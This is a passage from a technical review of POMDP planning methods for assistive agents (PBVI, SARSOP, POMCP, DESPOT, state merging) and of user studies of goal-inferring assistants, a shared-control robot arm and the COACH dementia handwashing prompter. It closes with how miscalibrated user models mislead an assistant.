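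### Planning for a sample of beliefs

Point-based value iteration (PBVI), which Pineau, Gordon and Thrun introduced in 2003, samples a set of beliefs and finds one good plan for each. Spaan's method, which did much better than QMDP on Tiger-grid, is also point-based.

For each belief in the sample and each action, PBVI computes the new belief that would follow each possible observation and finds the existing value vector that is best for that new belief. It combines these vectors into one new vector per action and keeps the best. With 100 beliefs and 100 existing vectors, the office assistant's three actions and five observations require 3 × 5 × 100 = 1,500 comparisons per belief, or 150,000 in total. An exact algorithm that listed every candidate vector would generate 3 × 100⁵ = 3 × 10¹⁰ vectors.

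Because each vector covers every state, the assistant can also use it at beliefs outside the sample. If the sample in the meeting example is 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8, PBVI finds the three useful plans that begin with waiting. It misses the plan to do nothing, which is best below 0.015, and the plan to delay the meeting immediately, which is best above 0.931. Missing these two plans loses at most 0.2 at any belief.

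PBVI begins with the agent's starting belief, simulates what might happen next, and adds new beliefs that are far from those it already has. Its error limit depends on how well the sample covers the space:

loss ≤ (R_max − R_min) · ε_b / (1 − γ)²

R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest rewards for any single action, and ε_b is the largest distance from any belief to the nearest one in the sample. This limit is useless for the task-management problem because forbidden actions make R_min minus infinity, so the limit is infinite however many beliefs are in the sample.

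A large finite penalty has much the same effect. If rewards range from −1,000 to 10, γ is 0.95 and ε_b is 0.1, the limit is 40,400, although no policy could earn more than 200 in total. The formula allows for the worst possible reward at every step, even though a sensible policy would avoid the forbidden action. PBVI may still find a good policy, but the designer can't tell from the limit how good it is or when to stop adding beliefs. EVA's limit doesn't depend on R_min, so large penalties don't affect it.

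The limit is also hard to calculate because finding the belief farthest from the sample is a difficult optimisation problem. On a robot-navigation test called Hallway2, Varakantham found that this took 143 seconds, about a quarter as long as PBVI's planning. In the conference paper, PBVI's limit for two such tests stopped improving once the sample had about 30 beliefs. With about 1,000 beliefs, the limit took too much computation to calculate.

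EVA was also faster than PBVI on problems without forbidden actions. On the Hallway test, it was 59.6 times as fast for the same error limit, even without counting the time to calculate PBVI's limit. But PBVI's policies earned more than EVA's on three of five test problems, less on one and the same on another. When both algorithms had the same time, EVA did better on four and tied on the fifth. So PBVI's policies can be better than its error limit suggests. Varakantham acknowledges having no results for HSVI2, a faster point-based solver.

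### Better samples and tighter upper bounds

SARSOP, a later point-based solver, concentrates its sampling on beliefs that the assistant would reach under a good policy. An even sample would also include beliefs that the assistant could reach only by acting foolishly, for example by asking the same question ten times in a row.

The best policy isn't known in advance, so SARSOP keeps a lower and an upper bound on the value of each belief. The value vectors provide the lower bound, since each corresponds to a plan the agent could follow. The upper bound comes from a more optimistic calculation. If one action's upper bound at a belief is below another action's lower bound, SARSOP can stop considering the worse action at that belief. The gap between the two bounds at the starting belief shows how far the policy's value could be from the best. Unlike PBVI's general formula, this gap reflects the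 particular problem and the work done so far, but it holds only for the starting belief.

Krale, Koops and colleagues (2025), in *Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs*, improved the upper bound that SARSOP starts from. They illustrate the problem with an agent that must guess which of two equally likely states it is in. A correct guess earns 1 and a wrong guess earns nothing. The agent can also wait, but it gets no information by waiting, and the state switches with probability 0.2 each time. It can't do better than guess at once, so the true value is 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.95, the different upper bounds are:

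| Upper bound | Optimistic assumption | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| QMDP | After waiting, the agent knows the present state | 0.95 |
| Fast informed bound, the usual starting point for SARSOP | After waiting, the agent knows what the state was one step ago | 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76 |
| Tighter informed bound | After waiting twice, the agent knows what the state was two steps ago | 0.68 × 0.95² = 0.61 |

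The 0.68 is the probability that the state has switched either twice or not at all, in which case the old information is still correct. A longer delay would tighten the bound further, but the computation grows quickly. Krale and colleagues also propose a version that combines the values of nearby beliefs more cleverly, and it gives exactly 0.5.

The largest speed-up came on a small maintenance problem with 16 states, in which the agent learns the machine's condition only by taking a measurement that carries a penalty. SARSOP took 612 seconds with its usual bound and 101 with the tighter informed bound. An assistant that can learn what its user wants only by asking has a similar problem, because an upper bound that assumes information carries no penalty is too optimistic when the agent has to decide whether to seek it.

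The gains on larger problems were smaller. After an hour on Hallway, the gap between the upper and lower bounds was 15 per cent of the lower bound with the tighter bound, compared with 21 with the usual one. On Hallway2, it was 135 per cent, compared with 156. On a problem with about 1,100 states, the tighter bound took so long to compute that SARSOP did worse with it than with the usual bound after ten minutes, and only slightly better after an hour. For problems without a goal that ends the task, the time saved increased as the discount factor approached 1, which may help assistants that run for a long time.

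SARSOP is also limited by problem size. On the largest test problem, which had 12,545 states, the gap was still about 14 per cent after an hour, whichever bound it started from. The user model with 204,800 states is 16 times as large. Barenboim and Indelman (2025) explain in *Online POMDP planning with anytime deterministic optimality guarantees* that solvers like SARSOP have to compute a full belief, with a probability for every state, at each point they consider.

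### Searching from the present belief

An assistant can choose one action for its current belief, observe the result, and then plan again, so it doesn't need a policy for every belief it might hold later. POMCP (partially observable Monte Carlo planning), which Silver and Veness introduced in 2010, does this without listing all the states.

POMCP represents a belief as sampled states called particles. A belief of 0.3 that the user is late might be 300 "late" particles and 700 "on time" ones. To update the belief after a location reading, the assistant simulates a reading for each particle and keeps the particles whose simulated reading matches the real one. After "far", it keeps about 240 of the "late" particles and 70 of the "on time" ones, so its belief rises to 240/310, or 0.774, as in the exact calculation.

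If the assistant then asks her and gets no answer, only about 158 of the original 1,000 particles are left. The belief of 0.911 is still correct on average, but a few more observations could leave the assistant with almost no particles, so it has to generate new ones.

POMCP chooses an action by simulating many possible futures. Each simulation begins with a randomly chosen particle and follows a series of actions and simulated observations. The results go into a tree that records, for each history of actions and observations, how well each action has done on average. To choose which action to try next in a simulation, POMCP calculates

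score(a) = average total reward after a + c · √(ln N / N_a)

N is the number of simulations that have reached this point, N_a is the number that then took action a, and c sets how much the algorithm explores. Suppose that after 100 simulations, asking has an average of −1.4 over 60 attempts and delaying the meeting has an average of −3 over 10 attempts. With c = 5, asking scores −0.01 and delaying scores 0.39, so POMCP simulates delaying again, since its average over only 10 attempts may be low by chance. When time runs out, the assistant takes the action with the highest average.

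An assistant that decides every few minutes has much more time for these simulations than a robot that decides several times a second. But Barenboim and Indelman point out that POMCP's guarantee is only asymptotic. POMCP's choice approaches the best one as the number of simulations grows without limit, but the designer can't tell how good it is after any given number.

### Planning on a fixed set of scenarios

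DESPOT also searches from the current belief, but first draws a fixed set of scenarios. Each scenario is a starting state and a sequence of random numbers that determine the result of any action the agent takes. The tree branches only on observations that occur in at least one scenario. With three actions and five observations, a full tree has 15¹⁰, or about 5.8 × 10¹¹, histories after ten steps. With 500 scenarios, it has at most 500 × 3¹⁰, or about 30 million. DESPOT usually explores only part of this smaller tree, guided by upper and lower bounds that can come from methods such as hindsight optimisation.

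A plan may look good only because it suits the scenarios that happened to be drawn. If the user is late with probability 0.3 and the assistant draws only five scenarios, there is a 17 per cent chance that she is on time in all five. Doing nothing then seems to have no risk. DESPOT counters this overfitting by penalising larger plans, so it chooses a complicated plan only if that plan does clearly better than a simple one.

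*DESPOT* (2016) proves that its method finds a nearly optimal policy if a small nearly optimal policy exists. This condition seems plausible for many autonomy decisions, which may need only a rule such as "ask, wait five minutes, then delay". In experiments, DESPOT was competitive with SARSOP on moderately sized problems. It could also handle much larger ones, with up to 10⁵⁶ states, on which it matched POMCP and sometimes did better.

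A user described by 93 features with four values each could be in any of about 10⁵⁶ states. Either algorithm might plan poorly for such a user, because a sampling method's performance depends less on the number of states than on how often it samples the events that affect the decision. If a state has a probability of 0.001, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of 1,000 particles represents it.

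An exact planner avoids an action if there is any chance that the user is in a state where she has forbidden it, but a sampling planner may miss that state and take the action. The assistant should therefore check important prohibitions separately, as Friday did with its safety constraints.

### Certainty about a sampled plan

Barenboim and Indelman show how to get definite bounds from a search that explores only some of the possible futures. Their method adds up the probability of every distinct future the search has visited. It then assumes that all the other futures turn out as well as possible to get an upper bound, and as badly as possible to get a lower bound.

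Suppose a search has covered 95 per cent of the probability for both asking and delaying, and that the total reward always lies between −12 and 0. The unexplored 5 per cent can reduce the expected reward by at most 0.6. If the explored futures contribute −1.2 for asking and −2.9 for delaying, the value of asking lies between −1.8 and −1.2, and the value of delaying between −3.5 and −2.9. The assistant can rule out delaying without further search, because its highest possible value is below the lowest possible value of asking. The search can stop once only one action remains.

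The bounds depend on how much probability the search has covered, so they can be tighter for a large problem with a concentrated belief than for a small problem in which everything is about equally likely. The method needs explicit transition and observation probabilities, while POMCP needs only a simulator. Forbidden actions are a problem here too, because if an unexplored future could have a reward of minus infinity, the lower bound is minus infinity until the search has covered every future.

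Adding these limits to POMCP and DESPOT showed how far their choices could be from the best and sometimes increased the reward they earned. Using the limits to choose actions did not help on Laser Tag, a considerably larger problem than the others, because the limits were too loose to distinguish between the actions. A version of POMCP that also used the limits to guide its search matched or beat the original on every test except one navigation problem. Barenboim and Indelman used simple limits on future rewards and expect better ones to help.

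### Merging states

A designer can also make the model smaller. POMDP dialogue managers, which choose a spoken dialogue system's next action when it may have misheard the user, did this by grouping user goals. A travel system with 100 departure cities, 100 destinations and seven days has 70,000 possible goals. At first the system can treat them all as one group. If the speech recogniser then outputs Leeds as the destination, the system splits them into a group of 700 goals with that destination and a group of 69,300 with other destinations. It needs only two probabilities, one for each group, until the user mentions something else.

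This grouping loses nothing as long as the system has no evidence that distinguishes the goals within a group. A dialogue manager may simplify further by choosing actions from only a summary of its belief, such as the probabilities of the two most likely groups. It must then act the same way on any two beliefs with the same summary, even if asking about the day would be better for one and asking about the destination would be better for the other.

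An assistant could group its user's states by the actions they call for. Being on the phone and writing a report might both count as "busy", because the assistant should leave the user alone in either case. But the two activities may not last equally long. Suppose they are equally likely at first, and that each minute a phone call has a 20 per cent chance of ending and a spell of writing has a 2 per cent chance. The merged state would have an 11 per cent chance of ending each minute. After ten minutes, the merged model gives a 31 per cent chance that the user is still busy, while the true figure is 46 per cent.

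The error also makes the assistant overvalue waiting. If she is still busy after ten minutes, she is probably writing, and her chance of becoming free in the next minute is only about 4 per cent, but the merged model still gives 11 per cent. A designer can safely merge states only if they are alike in their rewards, their observations and how they change.

An algorithm can also find a compact description of beliefs from data. Varakantham and colleagues describe a method by Roy and Gordon (2002) that collects a set of beliefs and uses a variant of principal component analysis to represent them with fewer numbers. Principal component analysis finds the few directions in which data varies most. For example, if an assistant's belief about its user's location is usually a single cluster on the map, a centre and a width may describe it almost as well as hundreds of separate probabilities. Varakantham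 and colleagues say this method scales well but offers only loose guarantees, or none, about the quality of the policy.

Designers can combine compression with any of the other methods, for example by merging user states until SARSOP can handle the model. SARSOP's gap would then show how close the policy is to the best one for the merged model, but not how much was lost by merging.

| Method | Guarantee | Cost | Main weakness |
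| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reachable beliefs | The best policy for every belief reachable from the allowed starting beliefs | Calculating limits on beliefs, then exact planning within them | Saves little if the user's state can change quickly |
| EVA | A loss no greater than a limit set in advance | Many linear programs | Too slow with a tight limit unless combined with reachable beliefs |
| PBVI | A loss limit based on the spacing of the sampled beliefs | One value vector per sampled belief, plus a hard calculation to find the limit | The limit is useless with forbidden actions or large penalties |
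| SARSOP | A measured gap between upper and lower bounds at the starting belief | Full belief updates over all states | The gap can remain wide on large problems |
| POMCP | The best choice with unlimited simulations | New simulations at every decision | Unknown quality after a limited time, and may miss rare states |
| DESPOT | Probably close to the best if a small, nearly optimal policy exists | A new search over sampled scenarios at every decision | May miss rare states |
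| POMCP or DESPOT with definite limits | Certain upper and lower bounds on the best value | Explicit probabilities and extra record-keeping | Loose limits on large problems |
| Merging states | None in general | Designing or learning the groups | Can hide differences that affect the right action |

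## What happened when such assistants were tried with people?

The guarantees of these planning methods hold only within the model, so they can't show whether an assistant helps real people. Three groups have tested POMDP-based assistants with people. One assistant opened doors and fetched ingredients in computer games, another helped people steer a robot arm, and the third reminded people with dementia how to wash their hands. Each had to infer something about the user that it couldn't observe, and none could ask the user questions.

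### Inferring the goal from the user's actions

In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (2006), Fern, Natarajan and colleagues describe an "assistant POMDP", in which the assistant observes everything except the user's goal, including each action the user takes. Each state pairs a world state w with a goal g, and the assistant cannot change the goal. The assistant takes one or more actions, then does nothing, which gives the user a turn. It tries to minimise the total cost of both its own actions and the user's.

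The assistant needs a model of the user, π(a | w, g), which gives the probability that a user with goal g takes action a in world state w. The user's actions serve as the observations, and since the goal never changes, the belief update needs only its correction step:

new P(g) ∝ P(g) · π(a | w, g)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the user wants wood, food or gold, and that the assistant starts with a belief of one third in each. The user opens the east door, which she would do with probability 0.7 if she wanted wood, 0.2 if she wanted food and 0.1 if she wanted gold. These numbers become the new beliefs. In the next room she goes east again, which she would do with probability 0.6 if she wanted wood or food and 0.1 if she wanted gold. The assistant's beliefs are now 0.76 for wood, 0.22 for food and 0.02 for gold.

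The assistant starts with no observations of the user, so it assumes that she is nearly rational. It solves her problem as an ordinary MDP without an assistant, then gives each action a probability that grows exponentially with how good the action is for her goal. This initial estimate counts as a certain number of imaginary observations. After each finished task, the assistant adds the user's real actions, so it learns her habits, such as which of two equally short routes she prefers.

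An exact solution would take too long, because the model changes every time the assistant learns something about the user. Fern and colleagues therefore tried two shortcuts, which they call myopic heuristics. The first is the QMDP approximation, which uses Q_g(w, a), the expected cost of action a for an assistant that knows the goal is g.

The second heuristic, policy rollout, takes the same average over goals but estimates Q_g by simulation. It tries one action by the assistant, lets a simulated user finish the task alone, and averages the cost over several runs.

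Neither heuristic accounts for the value of information. Fern and colleagues argue that this matters little here, because a user working towards a goal soon reveals it. They expect that an assistant that could ask questions would also need some lookahead, but they left questions out of their experiments.

### Doors, dishes and folders

Twelve graduate students in computer science played two games. In the first, the player crossed a grid of 49 cells to fetch something such as wood, food or gold, and had to open a door before every move. The assistant could open one door in advance each turn. The experimenters assigned the goals because players in earlier informal trials had sometimes changed their minds halfway. This excluded changes of goal from the experiment, which the assistant could not have represented because its model assumes that goals stay fixed.

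With the rollout heuristic, players needed 339 actions for tasks that would have taken at least 750 without help, an average saving of 55 per cent. With the other heuristic, they needed 435 instead of 882, a saving of 51 per cent. An assistant that opened doors at random would have saved 25 per cent, and one that knew the goal would have saved 78 per cent. Both heuristics therefore achieved roughly half of the possible improvement over random help.

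The figures of 750 and 882 for play without the assistant are the fewest actions that could have completed the tasks. Fern and colleagues calculated them instead of having people play unassisted, because data from human subjects were expensive to collect. Real players waste some moves, so this comparison probably understates the assistant's benefit. But it counts only actions, so it can't show whether the assistant made the game quicker or more pleasant.

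In the second game, players cooked dishes from recipes while the assistant fetched ingredients and did some of the preparation. With either heuristic, the assistant saved about 40 per cent of the player's actions. It often chose not to act, because many recipes shared ingredients and the player had to put a wrong one back on the shelf. A short follow-up with the same main title, *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (2006), reports that the cooking game had about 140,000 states. This was too many to solve even the MDPs that the first heuristic depends on, so the assistant used rougher estimates.

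*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) reports a later version of the cooking game, with eight recipes instead of seven. The assistant saved 64 per cent with rollouts and 54 per cent without them. The version without rollouts waited until the dish was fairly certain, while the version with rollouts acted on less certainty.

Another test used simulated players, based on the real ones, to see whether looking further ahead would help. In the door game, searching three steps ahead raised the saving from 54 to 62 per cent, but each decision took 2.6 seconds instead of 0.03. This result may overstate the gain with real players, because the search used the same model of the player that generated the simulated moves. In the cooking game, looking further ahead made no significant difference.

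The third test used a real office task. When someone opens or saves a file, a program called the folder predictor suggests three folders. An existing version by Bao, Herlocker and Dietterich made its suggestions once, from the user's past behaviour, and considered only folders she had used before and the folders above them. The POMDP-based assistant could consider all 226 folders and make new suggestions after every click. Fern and colleagues ran both on 810 logged requests, with these average numbers of clicks:

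| Folders considered | Suggestions made once | New suggestions after each click |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Previously used folders and those above them | 1.37 | 1.34 |
| All folders | 1.32 | 1.23 |

The standard Windows dialog needed 2.6 clicks. The existing predictor, which did not use a POMDP, had already made most of the improvement, and the new assistant removed another 0.14 clicks. The simulated user in this test always accepted a suggestion that shortened her path. The 2006 follow-up found that, in the first version of the test, the new assistant eliminated searches of more than six clicks, although the old predictor more often put the right folder first.

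Fern and colleagues acknowledge that simpler methods could have handled all of these tasks. They wanted a general framework so that designers would not have to write new rules for every application.

### How hard it is to help with an unknown goal

The journal article calls the general model a hidden-goal MDP. It is a POMDP in which the only hidden fact is the user's goal, which stays the same throughout a task. Fern and colleagues prove that, even with this restriction, deciding whether any policy reaches a given expected reward is PSPACE-complete. This holds even if every action has a deterministic outcome, although the same problem for general POMDPs is then only NP-complete. The difference arises because the user's choices in a hidden-goal MDP can still be random.

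Fern and colleagues' proof uses an odd user. Her goal is one clause of a logical formula. She and the assistant take turns setting the formula's variables, and she sets hers by tossing a coin, so her actions reveal nothing useful about the goal until the task is over. Real users are rarely this unhelpful, and the researchers therefore looked for a narrower model that excludes such cases.

In a helper-action MDP, the assistant has one helper action for each action of the user, such as opening the door she might go through next. If she then takes the matching action, the assistant earns a reward of 1. The model makes three further assumptions:

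- The user is competent without help.
- She always accepts an offer that suits her goal.
- A wrong offer does no harm.

The door game and the folder predictor fit this model. The cooking game doesn't, because a wrong ingredient makes extra work.

Planning is still PSPACE-complete in general, but a simple rule now has a strong guarantee. The assistant keeps a list of the goals consistent with everything the user has done and makes the offer that would suit the largest share of them, weighting each goal by how common it was to begin with. The assistant's regret is the number of offers the user rejects, since an assistant that knew the goal would never have one rejected.

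Each rejection removes at least half of the remaining probability. If the rejected offer suited at least half of it, all of those goals drop out. If the offer suited less than half, then whatever the user did instead suited no more than that, and only goals consistent with her choice remain. The expected number of rejections is therefore at most the entropy of the goals:

expected regret ≤ −Σ P(g) · log₂ P(g)

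With 226 equally likely goals, the limit on wrong offers is 7.8, so the assistant makes at most seven, however long the task takes. If one goal has a probability of 0.9 and the other 225 share the rest equally, the limit on the average number of wrong offers falls to about 1.25. An assistant that doesn't know how common the goals are can treat them as equally likely and still make no more wrong offers than log₂ of the number of goals. No rule can do very much better in every case, because in some problems any assistant must expect at least half that many wrong offers.

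Finding the best possible policy is easy in some versions of the model and hard in others:

| Model | Task | Difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden-goal MDP, certain outcomes | Reach a target expected reward | PSPACE-complete |
| Helper-action MDP, uncertain outcomes | Reach a target expected reward | PSPACE-complete |
| Helper-action MDP, certain outcomes, a fixed maximum number of acceptable actions for each goal | Minimise the worst-case regret | NP-complete |
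| Helper-action MDP, certain outcomes, at most one acceptable action for each goal | Minimise the worst-case regret | Polynomial time |

When the user has at most one acceptable action for each goal and situation, the simple rule also gives the best possible expected reward.

To minimise the worst-case number of rejections, the assistant draws a tree of the routes the user might take to her goals and calculates the tree's rank. A leaf has rank 0. A branching point takes the highest rank among its branches, plus 1 if two of them tie for it. The rank of the whole tree is the lowest limit on rejections that the assistant can guarantee. Eight goals in a balanced tree with two branches at every point give a rank of 3. If the goals lie along one main corridor, with one goal off to the side at each junction, the rank is 1, because the assistant can always guess that the user will stay in the corridor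 and will be wrong at most once.

These guarantees fail if the user turns down good offers. Some players of the door game always took the same route, whichever door the assistant had opened. An assistant that follows the simple rule would rule out the true goal after one such refusal. When a player did something unexpected, the assistant in the experiments lowered a goal's probability instead of ruling it out.

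### Helping someone steer a robot arm

Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, studied people who steer a robot arm with a joystick while the robot adds its own movements. The robot can detect the objects in front of it but not which one the user wants. Most earlier systems first predicted the goal and then helped the user reach it, which Javdani and colleagues call predict-then-act. Such a system gives little help until it can predict the goal with high confidence, which may not happen until the user has almost reached it.

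The robot can often help sooner, because one movement may be useful for several goals. If there are three bites of food on a plate, the fork has to point downwards whichever one the user wants.

The hidden state is again the user's goal, which the robot infers from the user's joystick movements. The less efficient a movement is for a user's goal, the less likely the user is to make it, so each movement shifts the belief towards the goals it serves well. The robot counts only the user's movements as evidence. If it also counted its own, moving towards a goal could strengthen its belief that the user wants that goal.

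The robot chooses a movement using the cost-to-go, the total cost it still expects before the user reaches her goal. Hindsight optimisation calculates this for each possible goal as though that goal were known, then averages the results, which is the same calculation as QMDP.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one cup is on the left and another is on the right. Moving left leaves a penalty of 4 if the user wants the left cup and 8 if she wants the right one, while moving straight ahead leaves a penalty of 5 either way. If the robot gives each cup a probability of 0.5, moving left has an average penalty of 6, so it moves straight ahead. It moves left only when the probability of the left cup exceeds 0.75. A predict-then-act system with a threshold of 0.75 would start to help at that same probability, but would do nothing before then.

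As with QMDP, the robot never gathers information on purpose. The true value of a belief is the lowest expected cost of any single plan, because the robot has to choose a plan before it knows the goal. The approximation reverses the order of the two steps:

true value: min over plans of Σ b(g) · cost(plan, g)

hindsight optimisation: Σ b(g) · min over plans of cost(plan, g)

In the second line, the robot can choose a different plan for each goal, so it has no reason to take an otherwise worse action to learn which goal the user has.

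Javdani and colleagues think this shortcut suits shared control because the user reveals her goal anyway by steering. They expect that a robot that gathered information on purpose would annoy her, because it would move the arm to wherever her next movement would best reveal her goal. The shortcut is also fast enough for the robot to update its help 50 times a second.

### Faster, but not always better liked

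The first experiment had ten participants, all with some experience of robotics. Each used both systems to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. They were faster with hindsight optimisation than with predict-then-act, and used the joystick less. But they felt less in control, and tended to prefer predict-then-act. Their average preference was 2.9 on a scale from 1 (predict-then-act) to 7 (hindsight optimisation), although with so few people the preference was not statistically significant. One participant recognised that hindsight optimisation was faster but disliked the feeling that it had "a mind of its own".

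The second experiment used a harder task. Participants used a robot arm sold as an aid for disabled people to spear one of three bites of food. The joystick controlled only two directions of movement at a time, so participants had to keep switching modes. Twenty-two able-bodied people completed five trials with each of four systems: the joystick alone, predict-then-act, hindsight optimisation, and a fully autonomous robot that chose the bite itself.

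Hindsight optimisation took 18.5 seconds on average. Predict-then-act gave no help 69 per cent of the time, and it took 29.4 seconds for its prediction to be confident enough for it to help. By then, most users had turned the fork downwards, which was the most tedious part. Participants speared their chosen bite more often with hindsight optimisation than with predict-then-act or the joystick alone. Eight of them never had to switch modes when using hindsight optimisation.

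This time participants ranked hindsight optimisation significantly above predict-then-act, but not significantly above the joystick alone, even though the joystick was slower and took more effort. The autonomous robot was the fastest, but people tended to rank it below the joystick, and many complained that it didn't let them choose their food. An assistant that saves its user time can still be unpopular if it takes away a decision she cares about.

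In the third experiment, 26 people each wrapped gifts alongside a robot. The person tied a ribbon around each of four boxes and the robot stamped them, so the robot had to predict which box the person would work on next and choose a different one. The robot using hindsight optimisation kept updating its prediction as it moved. The predict-then-act robot committed to a box once it was 50 per cent confident of the person's choice, and a third version stamped the boxes in a fixed random order.

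| | Fixed order | Predict-then-act | Hindsight optimisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average time for the robot to finish | 46.4 s | 56.7 s | 64.6 s |
| Average time for both to finish | 58.6 s | 60.6 s | 65.9 s |
| Participants who had a collision | 12 of 26 | 8 of 26 | None |

A collision here means the robot's hand came within 8 centimetres of the person's. Participants also waited less with hindsight optimisation than with the fixed order, 0.46 seconds compared with 1.62. But the whole task took longer, partly because the other two versions used a faster program to plan the arm's movements, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how the robot dealt with uncertainty. People gave lower ratings after a collision. Once Javdani and colleagues allowed for that, the choice of system made no measurable difference to the ratings.

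### Reminding people to wash their hands

COACH guides people with dementia through everyday tasks so that a caregiver doesn't have to watch all the time. The goal is known, since everyone at the sink is there to wash their hands, but COACH has to estimate how far the person has got, how severe their dementia is and how responsive they are that day.

Mihailidis, Boger and colleagues (2008), in *The COACH prompting system to assist older adults with dementia through handwashing*, tested the third version. Its predecessor used an ordinary MDP and so ignored responsiveness. In the new version, a camera above the sink tracks the person's hands and the towel, and COACH updates its belief from their positions. A policy computed in advance then selects one of five actions:

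1. Keep watching.
2. Give a spoken prompt with little guidance, such as a request to turn the water on.
3. Give a more specific spoken prompt, such as a suggestion to try the silver knobs.
4. Give a specific prompt together with a video of the step.
5. Call the caregiver.

COACH chose each prompt based on what had gone wrong and how the person had responded to earlier prompts. It usually began with a spoken prompt, moved on to video, and called the caregiver if nothing had worked. It modelled the level of dementia as changing over days and carried its estimate from one session to the next. It rated one of the six participants as moderately impaired and the other five as more impaired. The moderately impaired participant had the highest score on a standard test of mental ability, but he was not the best at washing his hands.

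The trial took place in a converted washroom at a care home in Toronto. Six people completed it, five with moderate dementia and one with severe dementia. Each washed their hands once every weekday for eight weeks, in alternating blocks of ten sessions without COACH and ten with it. These are the averages per session, where a person could complete at most five steps without the caregiver's help:

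| Participant | Steps without help, COACH off | Steps without help, COACH on | Caregiver interactions, COACH off | Caregiver interactions, COACH on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S1 (severe dementia) | 0.38 | 1.33 | 15.19 | 15.56 |
| S3 | 4.95 | 5.00 | 0.11 | 0 |
| S4 | 4.10 | 5.00 | 1.95 | 0 |
| S5 | 3.60 | 4.53 | 4.10 | 1.33 |
| S6 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 0.15 | 0 |
| S8 | 4.57 | 5.00 | 2.05 | 1.94 |

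With COACH, the five people with moderate dementia completed 11 per cent more steps without the caregiver and had about 60 per cent fewer interactions with her. Two people, S4 and S5, accounted for more than nine tenths of the drop in interactions. S3 and S6 hardly needed help to begin with. S8 regularly skipped the soap and ignored COACH's reminders, though she would respond to a human. This is hard to reconcile with her perfect score with COACH.

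S4 and S5 improved when COACH was introduced, got somewhat worse when it was taken away, and improved again when it came back, which suggests that practice alone did not cause the change. But the caregiver's role also changed. Without COACH, she stayed with the person and prompted whenever she thought it necessary, whereas with COACH she waited in the hallway and came in only if it called her or she was worried about the person's wellbeing. Her absence may explain some of the fall in interactions.

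The record of prompts supports this suspicion. Only 30 of COACH's 147 correct prompts led the person to complete the step. Without S1, who ignored nearly all of hers, the figure is 25 out of 74. But over their 100 or so sessions with COACH, the five people with moderate dementia completed about 46 more steps on their own than they would have at their earlier rate, so the prompts they followed account for only about half of the improvement. Mihailidis and colleagues suggest that COACH may have helped by waiting, because people sometimes carried on correctly after a pause that most caregivers would have interrupted.

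COACH also gave 152 prompts when nothing was wrong, slightly more than half of all its prompts. Some participants became irritated or confused, and one, S6, would tell it to shut up. Of the 152 false alarms, 107 told people to use the soap, and 59 of those came after they had already finished.

The belief update appears to have caused these late prompts. When someone spent a long time drying their hands, COACH's belief was correct at first, but over several seconds it drifted from "finished" back towards "hands not washed". The designers had built in this drift so that COACH could recover if it had wrongly registered someone as finished. For the next version, they planned a cutoff after which COACH would stop prompting and call the caregiver to collect the person.

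COACH missed only 18 errors, but after a missed error the person usually couldn't finish alone, and COACH often called the caregiver. Missed errors caused less frustration than false alarms.

### How much of the benefit came from the POMDP

The third version of COACH improved on its predecessor with a POMDP, better tracking, new recordings by a professional actor, and video. *Use of the physical environment to support everyday activities*, a systematic review of research on dementia, describes a separate study with eight people in which prompts with video worked better than sound alone. The two versions of COACH also had different participants, and nobody compared them directly. The trial therefore shows what the whole system did for six people, but not how much modelling hidden facts about them contributed.

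The robot-arm experiments come closer, since both systems tried to infer the user's goal and differed mainly in whether they waited to be confident of it before helping. They are good evidence that an assistant should act on its whole belief about the user's goal when one action serves several possible goals. In the feeding task, though, a simpler rule might have captured much of the benefit. Every bite required the fork to point downwards, so a robot that always turned the fork first could have done the most tedious part without inferring the user's goal.

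In the folder test, making new suggestions after each click saved 0.03 clicks when the assistant considered only familiar folders and 0.08 when it considered all of them. But an ordinary predictor could also update its suggestions after each click without planning ahead.

All of these experiments were small, and all except COACH lasted only a session or so. They also involved few possible goals. Participants in the robot experiments chose among three objects, three bites or four boxes, and the cooking game had at most eight recipes. The folder test had far more goals, and at least 2 × 10⁸ states, but no live users. Designers can most easily write good rules by hand for small problems, so such problems may understate the advantage of a POMDP. They also avoid most of the computational and modelling difficulties a larger assistant would face.

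A more serious gap is that none of these assistants could ask the person a question, so the trials did not test the main advantage of a POMDP over QMDP for an office assistant. To measure that advantage, researchers would have to give two groups the same assistant, with the same sensors and set of questions. One group's assistant would choose its questions with a POMDP policy, and the other's would follow a fixed rule, such as asking whenever its belief falls between two thresholds.

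## What happens when the model of the user is wrong, or the user reacts to the assistant?

An assistant that chooses its questions with a POMDP policy can apply Bayes' rule correctly and still become confident of something false if the numbers in its model are wrong.

In the late-user example, the assistant starts with a belief of 0.3 that the user will be late, and assumes that a punctual user's location signal reads "far" 10 per cent of the time. Suppose the true figure is 40 per cent, perhaps because GPS reception in her building is poor. After a "far" reading, the assistant's figures compare with the true ones as follows:

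| After a "far" reading | Assistant's figure | True figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability that she is late | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Expected cost of delaying the meeting | 1.68 | 2.62 |
| Expected cost of asking her | 1.77 | 1.46 |
| Expected cost of doing nothing | 7.74 | 4.62 |

The assistant delays the meeting, at an expected cost of about 2.6, when asking would have cost about 1.5.

The wrong number also affects what the assistant does before it gets the reading. The assistant calculates an expected loss of 1.12 if it waits for a free reading, then delays after "far" and does nothing after "near". The true expected loss of that plan is 1.96, compared with 1.3 for asking at once if she is sure to answer. With the right numbers, "near" lowers the probability of "late" only to 0.125, so the assistant would ask after either reading and the reading would have no value.

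Further readings from the same signal increase the assistant's confidence too fast. After two "far" readings, its belief is 0.96, but the true probability is 0.63.

### Finding the wrong number

Each belief update includes a prediction of how probable the reading was, so a designer can check those predictions against a log. In 100 meetings, the assistant expects about 31 "far" readings and gets about 52. The mismatch shows that the model is wrong but doesn't identify the error. A user who was late for 60 per cent of her meetings would also produce 52 "far" readings, even if the signal were as good as the designer thought. If the designer therefore raised the initial belief to 0.6, the predictions would match the log, but the assistant would be worse off than before. After a "far" reading, it would believe "late" with probability 0.92, when the true probability is still 0.46.

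Records of whether she turned up on time can settle the question. She would be on time for about 14 of 20 meetings, and the signal would read "far" in five or six of those 14. The model predicts one or two, and if it were right, the chance of five or more would be less than 1 per cent.

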